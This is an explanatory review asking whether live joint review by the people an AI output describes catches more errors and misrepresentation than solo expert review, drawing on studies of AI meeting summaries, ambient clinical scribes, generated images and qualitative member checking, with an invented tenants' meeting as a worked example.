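# Live Joint Review of AI Outputs by the People They Describe

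## The question, its terms and a worked example

AI systems now write much of the everyday text that describes people, such as meeting minutes, notes of medical appointments, photo captions and catalogue entries. They also make pictures of people and of the things people use. These outputs contain mistakes, so somebody has to check them. One option is an expert reviewer, someone trained to check that kind of output who does not belong to the group described. The expert usually works alone, after the output is finished. Another option is live joint review, in which the affected group (the people whom the output describes or whose words it reports) go through it together while it can still change. The question is whether live joint review catches more errors and more misleading portrayal than expert review does.

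The answer also bears on scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI work with limited human judgement when the work is too plentiful or too difficult to check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets out two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) stressed scarcity, since people have few hours for judging outputs and training has to use those hours well. Bowman and colleagues (2022) stressed ability, since the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills the task needs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main proposals, including debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments, and process reward models, which score each step of reasoning. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols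 in production, and reported no known literature on extending human oversight across large volumes of AI output. A meeting summary is not difficult in Bowman's sense, since anyone who attended can follow every line, but it is hard to check because often only particular people have the knowledge that exposes its faults.

### When an output describes a group

An output describes a group if it could lead a reader to believe something about who those people are, what they said or what they want. A meeting summary is the clearest case. According to *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of how AI meeting assistants fail, organisations increasingly treat these assistants' answers as authoritative records. Summaries also describe attendees in small, unplanned ways. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025),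 seven Microsoft employees saw AI recaps of their own meetings, and four found that the recaps used the wrong pronoun for them. This happened more often with non-Western names. Some of the four dismissed the error, while others felt uncomfortable.

"Ambient scribes" are systems that listen to an appointment and draft a clinical note for the physician to edit and sign. Each note describes one patient, but the scribes work across thousands of visits, so a fault that recurs with one kind of patient affects how that whole group is described. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had three medical students act out scripted appointments between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician. The interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. Of the ten that distorted the patient's words, one commercial scribe carried eight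 into its notes and another carried all ten. Of the ten that distorted the clinician's words, they carried over three and two respectively. Twenty mistakes are far too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is wide and disadvantages the patient.

A generated image can describe a group even though it quotes nobody and may show no actual person. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Some AI pictures of a guide cane, which a blind person uses to detect obstacles, looked like a walking stick. Participants pointed out that walking sticks belong mostly to sighted people, so the pictures had lost what marked the cane as a blind person's.

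### Factual error, omission and misrepresentation

A factual error is a statement that a record or an observation can show to be false. An omission is relevant material that the output leaves out. Misrepresentation is a portrayal that misleads about a group through framing, omission or stereotype, even if every statement in it is true. The categories overlap because an omission, though sometimes harmless, can be the only thing that makes a summary misleading.

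How far a record can settle the matter varies, and a trial at the University of California, Davis shows where the line falls. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians to check 356 AI drafts of notes from their own visits for four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Definition in the trial | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|
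| Accidental omission | Information the physician would have included | 18% |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | Material from the visit that the draft wrongly includes or misattributes | 9.3% |
| Bias | Inclusions or omissions that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients | 1.1% |

A recording of the visit can reveal hallucinations and most accidental inclusions. It cannot by itself establish an omission, because omissions are judged against what a particular physician would have written. It is even less useful for identifying bias, which is defined by a risk of later unfairness. The low figure for bias should therefore be treated with some caution. It reflects what physicians noticed when they reviewed notes of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and patients did not take part in the ratings.

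Omissions also get past checks that cover only false statements. Khairy and colleagues scored each answer from a meeting assistant for faithfulness (whether the transcript supports every claim) and completeness (whether the answer covers everything relevant). When they dropped the completeness score, the share of test questions that exposed a failure fell from 7.1% to 5.2%, because accurate answers that left out something critical now passed.

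Both scores use the transcript as the reference, but transcripts contain errors too. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), every automatic transcript contained errors, which made up around 10% of the content. Just under 40% of the errors were missing words. A summary can therefore be faithful to its transcript and still be wrong about the meeting. In one of Rabotin's scripted visits, the patient says "I do not hear that well", the interpreter leaves it out, and one scribe's note records "no other hearing problems". An English-speaking clinician who relied on the interpreter would not notice the error. A bilingual reviewer could catch it from the audio, but in the room the patient is the one who knows about it. By contrast, in a Dutch-language clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the heart drug nebivolol was misheard as "patient reports no fun", which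 a clinician with the medication list could correct without the patient's help.

There may be no record to consult when a reviewer checks for misrepresentation. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping as language that portrays the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats some trait as a mark of truly belonging. The trait can be flattering or neutral. The paper also separates what an output does from its effect on the world, and a reviewer can see only the first on the page. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) adds two ways to misrepresent a group by absence: leaving it out altogether, and showing it with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. The guide cane drawn as a walking stick is close to the second.

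Members of a group also don't always agree, so one member's verdict cannot simply be treated as the group's. For 33% of the images in Johnson's workshops, participants disagreed about whether the image was appropriate. Johnson and colleagues hold that cultural representation has no single ground truth.

### A tenants' meeting

An invented example shows these faults together. Thirty tenants of a Glasgow tower block meet to discuss repairs and a rise in their service charge. An AI notetaker records the meeting and drafts a one-page summary for the housing association that owns the block. The draft has four faults.

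- The treasurer said the charge would go up by £15 a month. The summary has £50.
- Mrs Petrie said she would accept the rise if the association mended the lift first. The summary credits the remark to Mr Lal, who opposes any rise.
- A tenant said that the caretaker's jacket was "on a shoogly peg", a Scots way of saying that his job was not safe. The summary lists a loose coat hook among the repairs.
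- Three ground-floor tenants complained of damp. The summary does not mention damp.

A reviewer can catch the misheard figure only by knowing the right one, either from having heard it or from the association's letter. An outsider with the letter can catch it as well as a tenant can. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI notetaking on simulated meetings, where the true content is known exactly. A system built on OpenAI models scored 68% on recalling numbers when given only the audio, and 88% when also given slides, emails and voice samples. A system built on Google's Gemini models scored 96% from the audio alone. This fault therefore depends heavily on the product, and supporting material can fix much of it.

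Spotting the misplaced remark requires knowing the people involved. A recording preserves Mrs Petrie's voice but doesn't identify her. Her neighbours can recognise her at once, and they would also find it odd that Mr Lal had softened. An expert needs voice samples or someone to ask. Systems have the same trouble. In Porada's tests, the OpenAI-based system assigned tasks to the right person 49% of the time from audio alone, and the Gemini-based system 7%. With the extra material, the figures rose to 69% and 63%. Wrong attribution also made up 16% of the 1,049 failures that Khairy and colleagues collected, but they were looking for hard questions, so that figure is not an estimate of how often the error occurs in daily use.

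The recording and the letter don't help with the coat hook, because the system may have transcribed every word correctly. The reviewer must know how people talk in Glasgow. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) explains that speakers of a standard language can work out much of a dialect's grammar, but the dialect's idioms come from local history and culture. Its example from Quebec translates literally as "fasten your toque with wire" and means "brace yourself". Language models showed the same weakness in *Beyond Understanding* (2025), doing about 10% worse on Egyptian Arabic idioms than on proverbs in standard Arabic. A trained reviewer who grew up in Glasgow would have the local knowledge needed here, as tenants do, and would also spot the mistake about the coat hook.

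The missing complaint is the hardest of the four because nothing in the summary is false. A reviewer must know that somebody raised the damp and judge that a complaint from three people out of thirty belongs in the summary. An expert can learn about the complaint by listening to the whole recording, but judging whether to include it depends on what the damp means to the people living with it.

AI summaries do seem to lean this way. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented those who thought so, the self-described minority, less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life, on a scale from 0 to 1. These gaps are rough, because the scores came from a trained judge model whose correlation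 with human ratings was only about 0.48. The summaries also represented statistically unusual opinions less well. The people who held these opinions overlapped by less than 10% with the self-described minority, so the text alone does not reveal who feels outnumbered. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) similarly found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates represented speakers of lower-resource languages (those with less text available for training) less faithfully, even when the system worked from official translations.

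It is not obvious that a room of tenants would restore the damp, either. Twenty-seven of them did not complain about it.

### Three differences at once

Suppose the tenants find all four faults and a solo expert finds two. The two arrangements differ in who reviews, whether the reviewers work together, and when they review, so this result alone doesn't show that the people described are better reviewers. The tenants may have found more because they know the block, because one tenant's remark jogged another's memory, or because the meeting was still fresh in their minds.

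In joint review, several people discuss the same output together. In separate review, each person checks it without seeing the others' judgements, and someone later combines those judgements. Review by one person is the simplest case of separate review. Live correction happens while a system is producing or presenting the output, before anyone relies on it. The three distinctions combine to give eight arrangements.

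| Who reviews | Together or apart | When | In the tenants' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | Together | Live | Tenants read the draft on a screen before the meeting closes and settle corrections aloud |
| Affected group | Together | Later | Tenants meet a week later to go through the circulated summary |
| Affected group | Apart | Live | Each tenant flags faults on a phone as the draft appears, without seeing other flags |
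| Affected group | Apart | Later | Each tenant sends written comments on a copy |
| Experts | Together | Live | Two trained minute-takers confer as the draft appears |
| Experts | Together | Later | A panel of trained checkers discusses the summary next day |
| Experts | Apart | Live | One trained checker corrects the draft as it appears |
| Experts | Apart | Later | One trained checker reads the summary next day |

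The question compares the top row with the bottom row. To isolate one cause, a test has to keep the other two columns the same. For example, it could compare tenants with experts when both work separately and review the next day. Thirty tenants may also notice more than one person would, even without discussion, so a fair test of discussion compares a group with the same number of people working separately.

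### No direct comparison so far

Searches of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no study that gives the same AI outputs both to a live group of the people the outputs describe and to an expert working alone. Such a study may exist in medical or social-science journals, where those searches would miss it.

The closest match is a system that lets people in a meeting correct who said what. He, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, show participants a short running summary. Anyone who spots a wrong name tells the system aloud or by typing, and the system moves the words to the right speaker and stores a sample of that speaker's voice for next time. On 16 recorded meetings, speaker errors fell from 22% to 10%, though a better way of splitting the audio brought them to 17% on its own. The corrections in this test came from a language model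 that played the participants and had access to the true transcript. When He and colleagues checked its corrections on a training sample, about 79% were accurate. Their one trial with people involved three co-authors, who made 13 corrections over three sessions. The study included no expert for comparison, and the system addresses only the second of the tenants' four faults.

Each of the other studies fits a different row of the table. Asthana's seven employees reviewed their recaps individually, after the meeting. Five of them wanted to edit the notes together with colleagues, which is evidence of demand for joint editing but not of its accuracy. Taylor's physicians also worked alone and later. They fit neither label neatly because they were trained reviewers who had also taken part in the conversation. Johnson's participants met in workshops, but they reviewed finished images, and no expert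 judged the same set alone.

The answer therefore has to come from partial comparisons of insiders with outsiders, groups with the same number of people working separately, and early correction with late correction. Adding up these results assumes that each difference has the same effect regardless of the other two, which could easily be false. For example, discussion may help thirty tenants who each remember a different part of the evening more than it helps two experts who have read the same page.

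## The case for review by the people described, together and live

Supporters of joint live review can give three reasons for it: the people described know things that no outsider knows, discussion pools what each of them knows, and people have a claim to a say in how others describe them. If the first two are right, joint review should find more errors, which evidence could contradict. The third is about fairness and would stand even if a trained checker caught every error that the group catches.

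This position draws heavily on qualitative research, where interviewers have long had to decide whether to show interviewees what they have written about them. It also draws on archives and datasets that the people described help to write.

### What members know and what they are owed

The argument from knowledge is clearest when the record itself is wrong. In *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) give the example of an interviewee who names Dr Smith and later changes the name to Dr Jones. The recording and the transcript agree, so an outsider comparing them finds nothing wrong. Hagens and colleagues think that in most such cases only the interviewee can detect the error.

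Members may also know what a practice means to the people who follow it. In *Challenging hierarchical research relations and improving research trustworthiness*, Caretta (2014) describes giving participants in Kenya and Tanzania pamphlets about the research in their local languages. The participants could correct or add to what they had said earlier, and Caretta could find out where she had misunderstood their communities. The blind participants who objected to the guide cane drawn as a walking stick supplied the same kind of knowledge. These examples show that insiders sometimes have an advantage, but not how often.

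The argument from discussion starts from the fact that a group can pool its knowledge, so no single Glasgow tenant has to know enough to correct all four faults in the summary. Collecting written comments would also pool that knowledge, so there has to be a further reason to meet. One person's correction might remind another of something, or people who offer conflicting corrections might be able to resolve them on the spot.

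There are several versions of the argument that people have a right to a say in what is written about them. Caretta draws on feminist writing that objects to a hierarchy between researchers and the people they study. Hagens and colleagues make a narrower point about consent, that research participants often have a right to withdraw what they said but can hardly use it if nobody shows them the transcript. UK and EU data protection law gives people a similar right to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data and complete incomplete data. That right would probably help Mr Lal, because the summary credits him with a view he does not hold, but it does less for the ground-floor tenants, whom the summary does not mention.

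People can also have a weak or strong say in what is written about them. Urry, Chur-Hansen and Scholz (2024), in *From member checking to collaborative reflection*, invited clinicians to comment on the results of a study they had taken part in, without intending to change those results. Hagens's interviewees could delete whatever they liked. Joint live review is nearer the strong end, because the group can change the output before anyone uses it.

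*The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness* (Lane and Bourdo, 2026) separates accuracy from fairness. John Lane is a researcher, and Karmin Bourdo is the school principal whose leadership he studied for a year. They call an account empirically trustworthy if it is accurate and credible, and a researcher relationally trustworthy if he or she protects the interests of the people who took part.

Giving people a say over how they are described doesn't always improve the record. In Hagens's study, seven interviewees exercised their right to remove statements from their transcripts. They removed 39 in total, mostly opinions, and two of the seven took out especially important or controversial remarks. The study's ethics rules kept this material out of the analysis, which left the data poorer. Conversely, an expert who corrects the £50 figure and restores the mention of damp produces an accurate summary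 without consulting any tenants.

A right to a say does not always require a meeting, since tenants can also have their say in written comments. The case for meeting is stronger when a question concerns the whole group, such as whether the damp is important enough to include in a one-page account of what the tenants want. It is hard to see how one tenant could settle that for the other twenty-nine, though a meeting may not settle it either.

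### How member checking works

Member checking means returning data or findings to research participants so that they can confirm, correct or dispute them. Lincoln and Guba (1985), quoted by Lane and Bourdo, called it the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility". One worry behind the practice is that the same researcher often collects and interprets the data, and may impose their own beliefs without noticing.

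According to *Shedding the cobra effect* (Varpio, Ajjawi and colleagues, 2017), the technique began as a continuous process during analysis and gradually shifted towards a check at the end. The early version is closer to live correction because participants could influence the account while researchers were still developing it.

Researchers now use the term for quite different procedures. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Member checking*, compare the main ones:

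| What goes back | To whom | What the check can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript | The interviewee | Correct factual details, but not test the later analysis | People may dislike seeing their speech in print, or delete data |
| Transcript, discussed in a second interview | The interviewee, with the researcher | Confirm or revise the meaning of what the person said | It is hard to disagree with a researcher who is present |
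| The researcher's reading of one interview | The interviewee, with the researcher | Test that reading, but not the combined findings | The same |
| Findings, discussed in a focus group | Several participants, or others with similar experiences | Confirm or dispute findings and produce new material | The group may silence a lone dissenter |
| Themes drawn from all the interviews | Each participant | Show whether people recognise their own experience | Missing replies weaken any conclusion |

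Only the focus group is joint review in the sense used here, and Birt and colleagues say that researchers seldom use it for member checking. Their one example had seven participants, two of whom did not attend. *Using member checking in interpretive research practice* (Iivari, 2018) also examines member checking as a collective activity and presents this as a new approach.

Birt and colleagues developed their own version, "synthesised member checking", in a study of how people with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, had decided to seek help. It has five steps:

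1. The researchers wrote a four-page summary of their themes in plain language, with anonymous quotations and blank space for comments.
2. Specialist nurses checked who could receive it. Of the 63 people interviewed, two had died, seven were too ill, and the nurses were unsure of the addresses of four.
3. The remaining 50 people received the summary by post and had two weeks to return it. A covering letter explained that the results were interim and asked what they would change.
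4. The researchers recorded who replied. Twenty-eight people did, 16 of them with substantial comments. Younger people were less likely to reply.
5. The researchers coded the comments in the same way as the original interviews and looked for cases that did not fit.

Birt and colleagues planned to reanalyse any theme that participants could not recognise, but decided they did not need to. Only a couple of people rejected any of the statements. One statement was that people sometimes think a change in their skin is not serious enough for a doctor. One participant wrote "not in my case". Another also said no, and blamed the rushed atmosphere at the doctor's surgery. The researchers took the second answer as support for a different finding, about how health services affect the decision to seek help. The low number of objections is fairly weak evidence that the themes were right, because some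 questions took the form "do you agree?", which makes yes the easy answer.

How a researcher should respond to a participant's objection depends partly on what the researcher thinks an account is for. Varpio and colleagues contrast two views. In the first, there is one truth to recover, so the researcher has to change the analysis, or at least reach a version that participants accept as fair. In the second, researcher and participant each construct meaning from their own position, so both readings can stand even when they conflict.

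Lane and Bourdo offer a more practical rule. The researcher should revise where this makes the account both more accurate and fairer, compromise where accuracy does not suffer, and otherwise hold firm. Their own case did not test the rule very hard, since Bourdo agreed with the findings overall and pointed out some minor factual mistakes and omissions over lunch. She found it hard, though, to read that some teachers had thought her leadership intimidating. Lane admits that he took more than three months to answer her offer to meet, and that he often hopes participants will decline to read what he has written.

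### What changes when participants check

Varpio and colleagues complain that researchers in their field, the education of health professionals, rarely say what a member check changed. Hagens and colleagues counted. They sent 51 health policy interviewees their own transcripts, which a researcher had already compared with the recordings. Twenty-two replied, and 16 of those made changes:

| Change | Number |
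|---|---|
| Rewording and minor clarification | 204 |
| New statements | 43 |
| Transcription errors or gaps corrected | 39 |
| Statements removed | 39 |
| Missing details supplied, such as a name | 11 |
| Wrong details corrected | 6 |

Hagens and colleagues concluded that the exercise added little to the accuracy of the transcripts. Most of the corrected transcription errors were minor, and the team thought a researcher could fix such errors by checking the recording and asking interviewees about specific gaps. The six wrong details are better evidence for the argument from members' knowledge, though six is a small number from 51 invitations. Two people added substantial new insights. Most of those who revised their transcripts changed them so much that the text no longer matched what they had said.

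Participants in a smaller study, *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals* (2026), found even less to correct. Fifteen received printed transcripts within a week of their interviews. Twelve confirmed them unchanged, three made minor clarifications, and nobody asked for anything to be removed.

Returning transcripts to participants is a limited test, because the researcher has not yet interpreted anything. Two other studies from 2026, both of people who use AI in software work, returned findings instead, and their results differ sharply. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners about how their teams supervise AI-written code, then presented preliminary findings to four of them in a single session. The participants confirmed some claims, qualified or contradicted others, and supplied examples and new framings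 that went into the final paper.

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company. They invited all 21 to check the findings, and 12 accepted. Each received a 15-page report and then discussed it in an individual interview. For each finding, the interviewer asked whether it matched the person's experience, whether it was inaccurate or overstated, and whether anything was missing. These follow-up interviews produced useful explanatory material, but no interpretation changed.

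It is tempting to credit the group session with the difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways:

- Stolze and Strässle brought preliminary findings, while Alami and colleagues brought a long written report. Rough findings are easier to change.
- With five interviewees, one person's objection bears on a fifth of the evidence. With 21, it bears on much less.
- A claim about how teams review code may be easier to contradict than a claim about anxiety or loss of meaning.
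- One of the four people in the group session is a co-author of the paper, and the only point that the paper explicitly places in the session is his.
- Neither paper counts the objections, and in both the researchers decided what amounted to a change.

To isolate the effect of the group, a study would have to take one draft at one stage and randomly assign similar people to review it in a joint session or in individual interviews. It would also need an independent way to tell whether the changes were improvements.

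The Danish study also suggests that a group might have said less. One participant said that colleagues had discussed some of the findings in corridors and at lunch, but "never openly confronted them". A joint session might have brought those conversations into the open, but it might also have kept people quiet, since some staff already hid their experiences with AI for fear of their colleagues' judgement. The 12 people who checked the findings included the director of the company's AI programme, through whom the researchers had recruited everyone else.

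Both research teams made mistakes about who said what, which was the second fault in the tenants' summary. Before publication, Stolze and Strässle used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to recheck quotations against the transcripts, and found several that they had credited to the wrong participant. Alami and colleagues twice quote a remark that the experiments people shared were not relevant to the speaker's role. They credit it once to participant 10, but elsewhere introduce the speaker as participant 9 and label the quotation as participant 11's. The people who checked the findings may never have seen these passages, and code numbers would have made the errors hard to spot. Members can apply what they know only to the material they are shown, so they will not catch a misattributed remark if they see only general themes.

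### The critics and the replies

Thomas reviewed the published literature on member checks in 2017 and found little evidence that they improved research findings. Some of this lack of evidence may reflect poor reporting, if researchers in other fields leave out the changes that checks led to as often as Varpio and colleagues say medical education researchers do. But supporters cannot claim that the published evidence favors member checks, and critics have given several reasons why the checks might fail.

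Varpio and colleagues note that participants may hold back honest criticism out of deference, because they see the researcher as the expert. Birt and colleagues cite Estroff's (1995) suggestion that patients may accept a researcher's account much as they accept a doctor's decision about treatment. Sending the material by post keeps the researcher out of the room, and Birt's covering letter told people in effect that they could disagree. Participants also do not always defer. Madill and Sullivan (2017) examined awkward moments in three member checks from different psychology projects and found participants challenging the researchers as well as expressing ambivalence. A group may make it easier to challenge an outsider, but it also creates pressure from other members.

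Participants may also reasonably change their minds in the months that can pass between an interview and a check. Their objections then reflect their present opinion, while the account describes an earlier one. Birt and colleagues welcomed later reflections as further data, whereas the HIV study accepted clarifications but excluded new information. Checking an AI summary before a meeting ends cuts the gap from months to minutes, which is one reason to do the review live, though a tenant may still regret a remark and want it removed.

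A third objection is that findings usually combine many interviews, while each participant knows only his or her own, so people may fail to recognise themselves in a sound account. Janice Morse (2015), whose argument Lane and Bourdo discuss, advised against member checking altogether. In her view, a disagreement leaves the researcher in an awkward position with no clear way to resolve it, and the researcher's training must take precedence over the participant's judgement of the analysis. Birt and colleagues reply that if a study aims to understand people's experiences and perhaps to change practice, those people should still be able to find their experiences in the results.

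Thomas's review suggests that member checks are unlikely to be relevant to research that aims at general theory, but may be justifiable where the aim is to represent people or involve them. Meeting minutes are plainly meant to represent people. The objection about synthesis is also weaker for minutes than for interview research, because the tenants all heard the discussion being summarized. It applies fully to an AI summary of a thousand separate survey answers, because no respondent has seen the others' answers.

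Lane and Bourdo cite Motulsky (2021) among those who warn that checking can also burden both sides and cause participants embarrassment or pain. Several of Hagens's interviewees disliked seeing their own grammar, and some admitted that they had not read carefully because the transcripts were too long. A one-page summary takes much less effort to read, but it could still hurt someone who sees an unflattering description of themselves on a screen in front of their neighbours.

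Most of these criticisms concern accuracy. Lane and Bourdo point out that Morse objects on methodological grounds and does not seem to consider the ethical reasons for letting people challenge the findings. Even if Morse is right that member checking is a poor way to validate research, participants may still be entitled to see and answer what others write about them.

### Records that people help to write

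Birt and colleagues suggest that member checking may become redundant when participants guide and challenge research from start to finish. In participatory documentation, institutions apply that approach to records, catalogues and datasets by making them with the people described in them.

Photographers in the Canadian Arctic often did not record the names of the Inuit they photographed. In the early 2000s, Library and Archives Canada began Project Naming with Nunavut Sivuniksavut, a college programme for young Inuit. Students took digital copies of the photographs to elders, who named the people they recognised. A trained archivist in Ottawa could have improved the captions' wording and dates, but would rarely have known the names.

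Mukurtu, an archive platform that grew out of work with Warumungu people in central Australia, handles disagreement differently from most member checks. A community can add its own description of an item alongside the institution's, so neither has to overrule the other. The community can also decide who may see the item. This works well in a catalogue, which has room for two descriptions, but is harder in a one-page summary that a housing officer will skim.

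World Wide Dishes, a dataset that Magomere, Ishida and colleagues released in 2024, applies the idea to AI. People used a public website to describe dishes they knew, and the dataset covers 765 dishes with names in 131 local languages. The team used it to test language models and image generators. In a pilot review, people from five African countries and the United States also judged AI-generated pictures of dishes from their own countries. The models did poorly overall, though better on American dishes than on African ones. Some outputs were culturally misleading as well as inaccurate. People contributed to the website separately, so the dataset supports the argument from members' knowledge more than the argument from discussion.

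Under a stricter design, the Glasgow notetaker could not send its summary to the housing association until the tenants had confirmed it. Whoever wrote that rule would have to decide how to treat silence, since only about half of the people whom Hagens, Birt and Alami invited to check anything did so. If silence blocks release, many summaries will never reach the association, but if it counts as consent, a few active tenants may end up speaking for everyone. Asking people before they leave the room should get more answers, which is a practical reason to review together and live even if discussion doesn't make anyone more accurate.

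The rule would also have to specify who confirms what. A system could send each line to the person best placed to check it, such as the £15 to the treasurer and Mrs Petrie's remark to Mrs Petrie. But nobody would be asked to check the damp, because the summary doesn't mention it. Birt and Alami both asked participants what was missing as well as whether the findings were right. Unless the confirmation screen includes a question about what is missing, the tenants could approve the summary with the damp still left out.

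## The case for one trained reviewer working alone

A trained reviewer could notice that the summary leaves out the damp without asking any tenants. The reviewer would only have to play the recording and check that the summary mentions every repair somebody raised. Supporters of solo expert review think that a careful person with the source material and a clear standard can find most faults in AI outputs this way, and that assembling the people described takes a lot of effort for a small gain in accuracy.

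Some reasons for this view concern accuracy. An expert can apply the same criteria to every output, knows which mistakes AI systems tend to make, and has time to check the recording. An expert also works without neighbours present, whereas a tenant who passes Mr Lal on the stairs every day may not want to argue in public about what he said.

Other reasons are practical. A clinic cannot show one patient's note to other patients, and a housing association should not put a tenant's remark about rent arrears on a screen in front of other tenants. A ten-minute review takes up one person's time instead of thirty people's. If the summary turns out to be wrong, the association knows which reviewer to ask.

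Tenants reviewing as a group could also use a written rubric (a list of criteria) and replay the recording. They would find it harder to match the expert's confidentiality, low cost and clear responsibility. The expert is also free from peer pressure, but may feel pressure from the housing association if it pays for the review.

An expert who has the source material should catch the £50 figure every time, and a rule that the summary must list every reported repair would restore the mention of damp. An expert from outside Scotland will probably miss the coat hook mistake in the summary of Mrs Petrie's remark, unless the odd mention of a caretaker's jacket prompts them to look up the phrase.

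### What clinicians find in AI-drafted notes

Clinical notes provide the best evidence on expert review, because trained people already check large numbers of AI-drafted notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. Clinicians have usually taken part in the conversation, so the results probably overstate what an outside expert would catch.

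In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to produce 7,545 notes. Physicians checked 356 of the drafts. For each fault, Taylor and colleagues asked the physician to rate the possible harm to the patient if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Fault | Notes with the fault | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
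|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 64 | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Hallucinations were about twice as likely as omissions to be serious. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which nobody had proposed. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. In total, 19 notes, or 5.3%, had a fault rated 4 or 5. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained one, though the sample was not random. The physicians were volunteers who judged severity by their own standards, and most evaluated fewer notes than the project asked for.

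Experts can also learn where a machine is likely to go wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to search the resulting 565 notes for errors. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Some of the patterns would surprise a reader who expected human mistakes:

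- Notes of telephone consultations described physical examinations, which could not have happened.
- When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.
- A heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange became one that the clinic had done that day.

None of the products had access to a patient record, and access might have prevented some of the invented names and dates. Without those two kinds of error, the rate was 24.8%. Someone checking the tenants' summary who knew these patterns would ask whether each repair listed as done had only been promised.

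*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with the final notes from 200 encounters. The sample covered 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and contained 713 edits. One edit could involve several kinds of content, so the shares for each kind add up to more than 100%.

| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
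| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context, such as living situation | 17.8% |
| Name, age, pronouns or other identifying details | 8.8% |
| Lay words swapped for medical terms, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

Many of these edits draw on knowledge that patients rarely have. Clinicians replaced "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy" and changed "due to" to "likely due to" where the cause was not established. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) likewise found that clinicians added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them.

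However, an edit is not necessarily a correction. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were right, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. Some edits also removed the patient's point of view by deleting or rewriting phrases such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". Guo and colleagues class these edits as turning conversational language into standard chart language. The edited note is easier for another doctor to use, but the patient might regard the change as a new omission.

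UK general practitioners who use AI scribes say they regularly find errors. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used AI scribes. Of these users, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, while 14% rated them significant to critical. 41% said they corrected nearly all the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. The survey doesn't show whether those who corrected little had good drafts or read them carelessly.

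The survey also gives a reason for caution about meetings, since 38% of the users reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 31% reported more when the patient's main language was not English.

A survey of doctors can count only the errors they noticed. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to review AI notes, argues more broadly that studies of clinics that have adopted scribes measure time saved and workload, but do not establish whether clinicians catch the errors.

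### Consistency and accuracy

Supporters of expert review also expect trained people to apply a standard more evenly than untrained people. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) provide some evidence in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*. They asked whether Reddit comments inappropriately targeted a person or group. Three experts labelled 39 conversation threads, and five paid crowd workers labelled the same threads and several hundred others.

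The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two of the experts gave the same answer on 199 of 248 items, or 80%. Given how often each of them used the label, chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so their kappa was about 0.6. Averaged over all pairs, kappa for single comments was 0.58 among the experts and 0.36 among the crowd.

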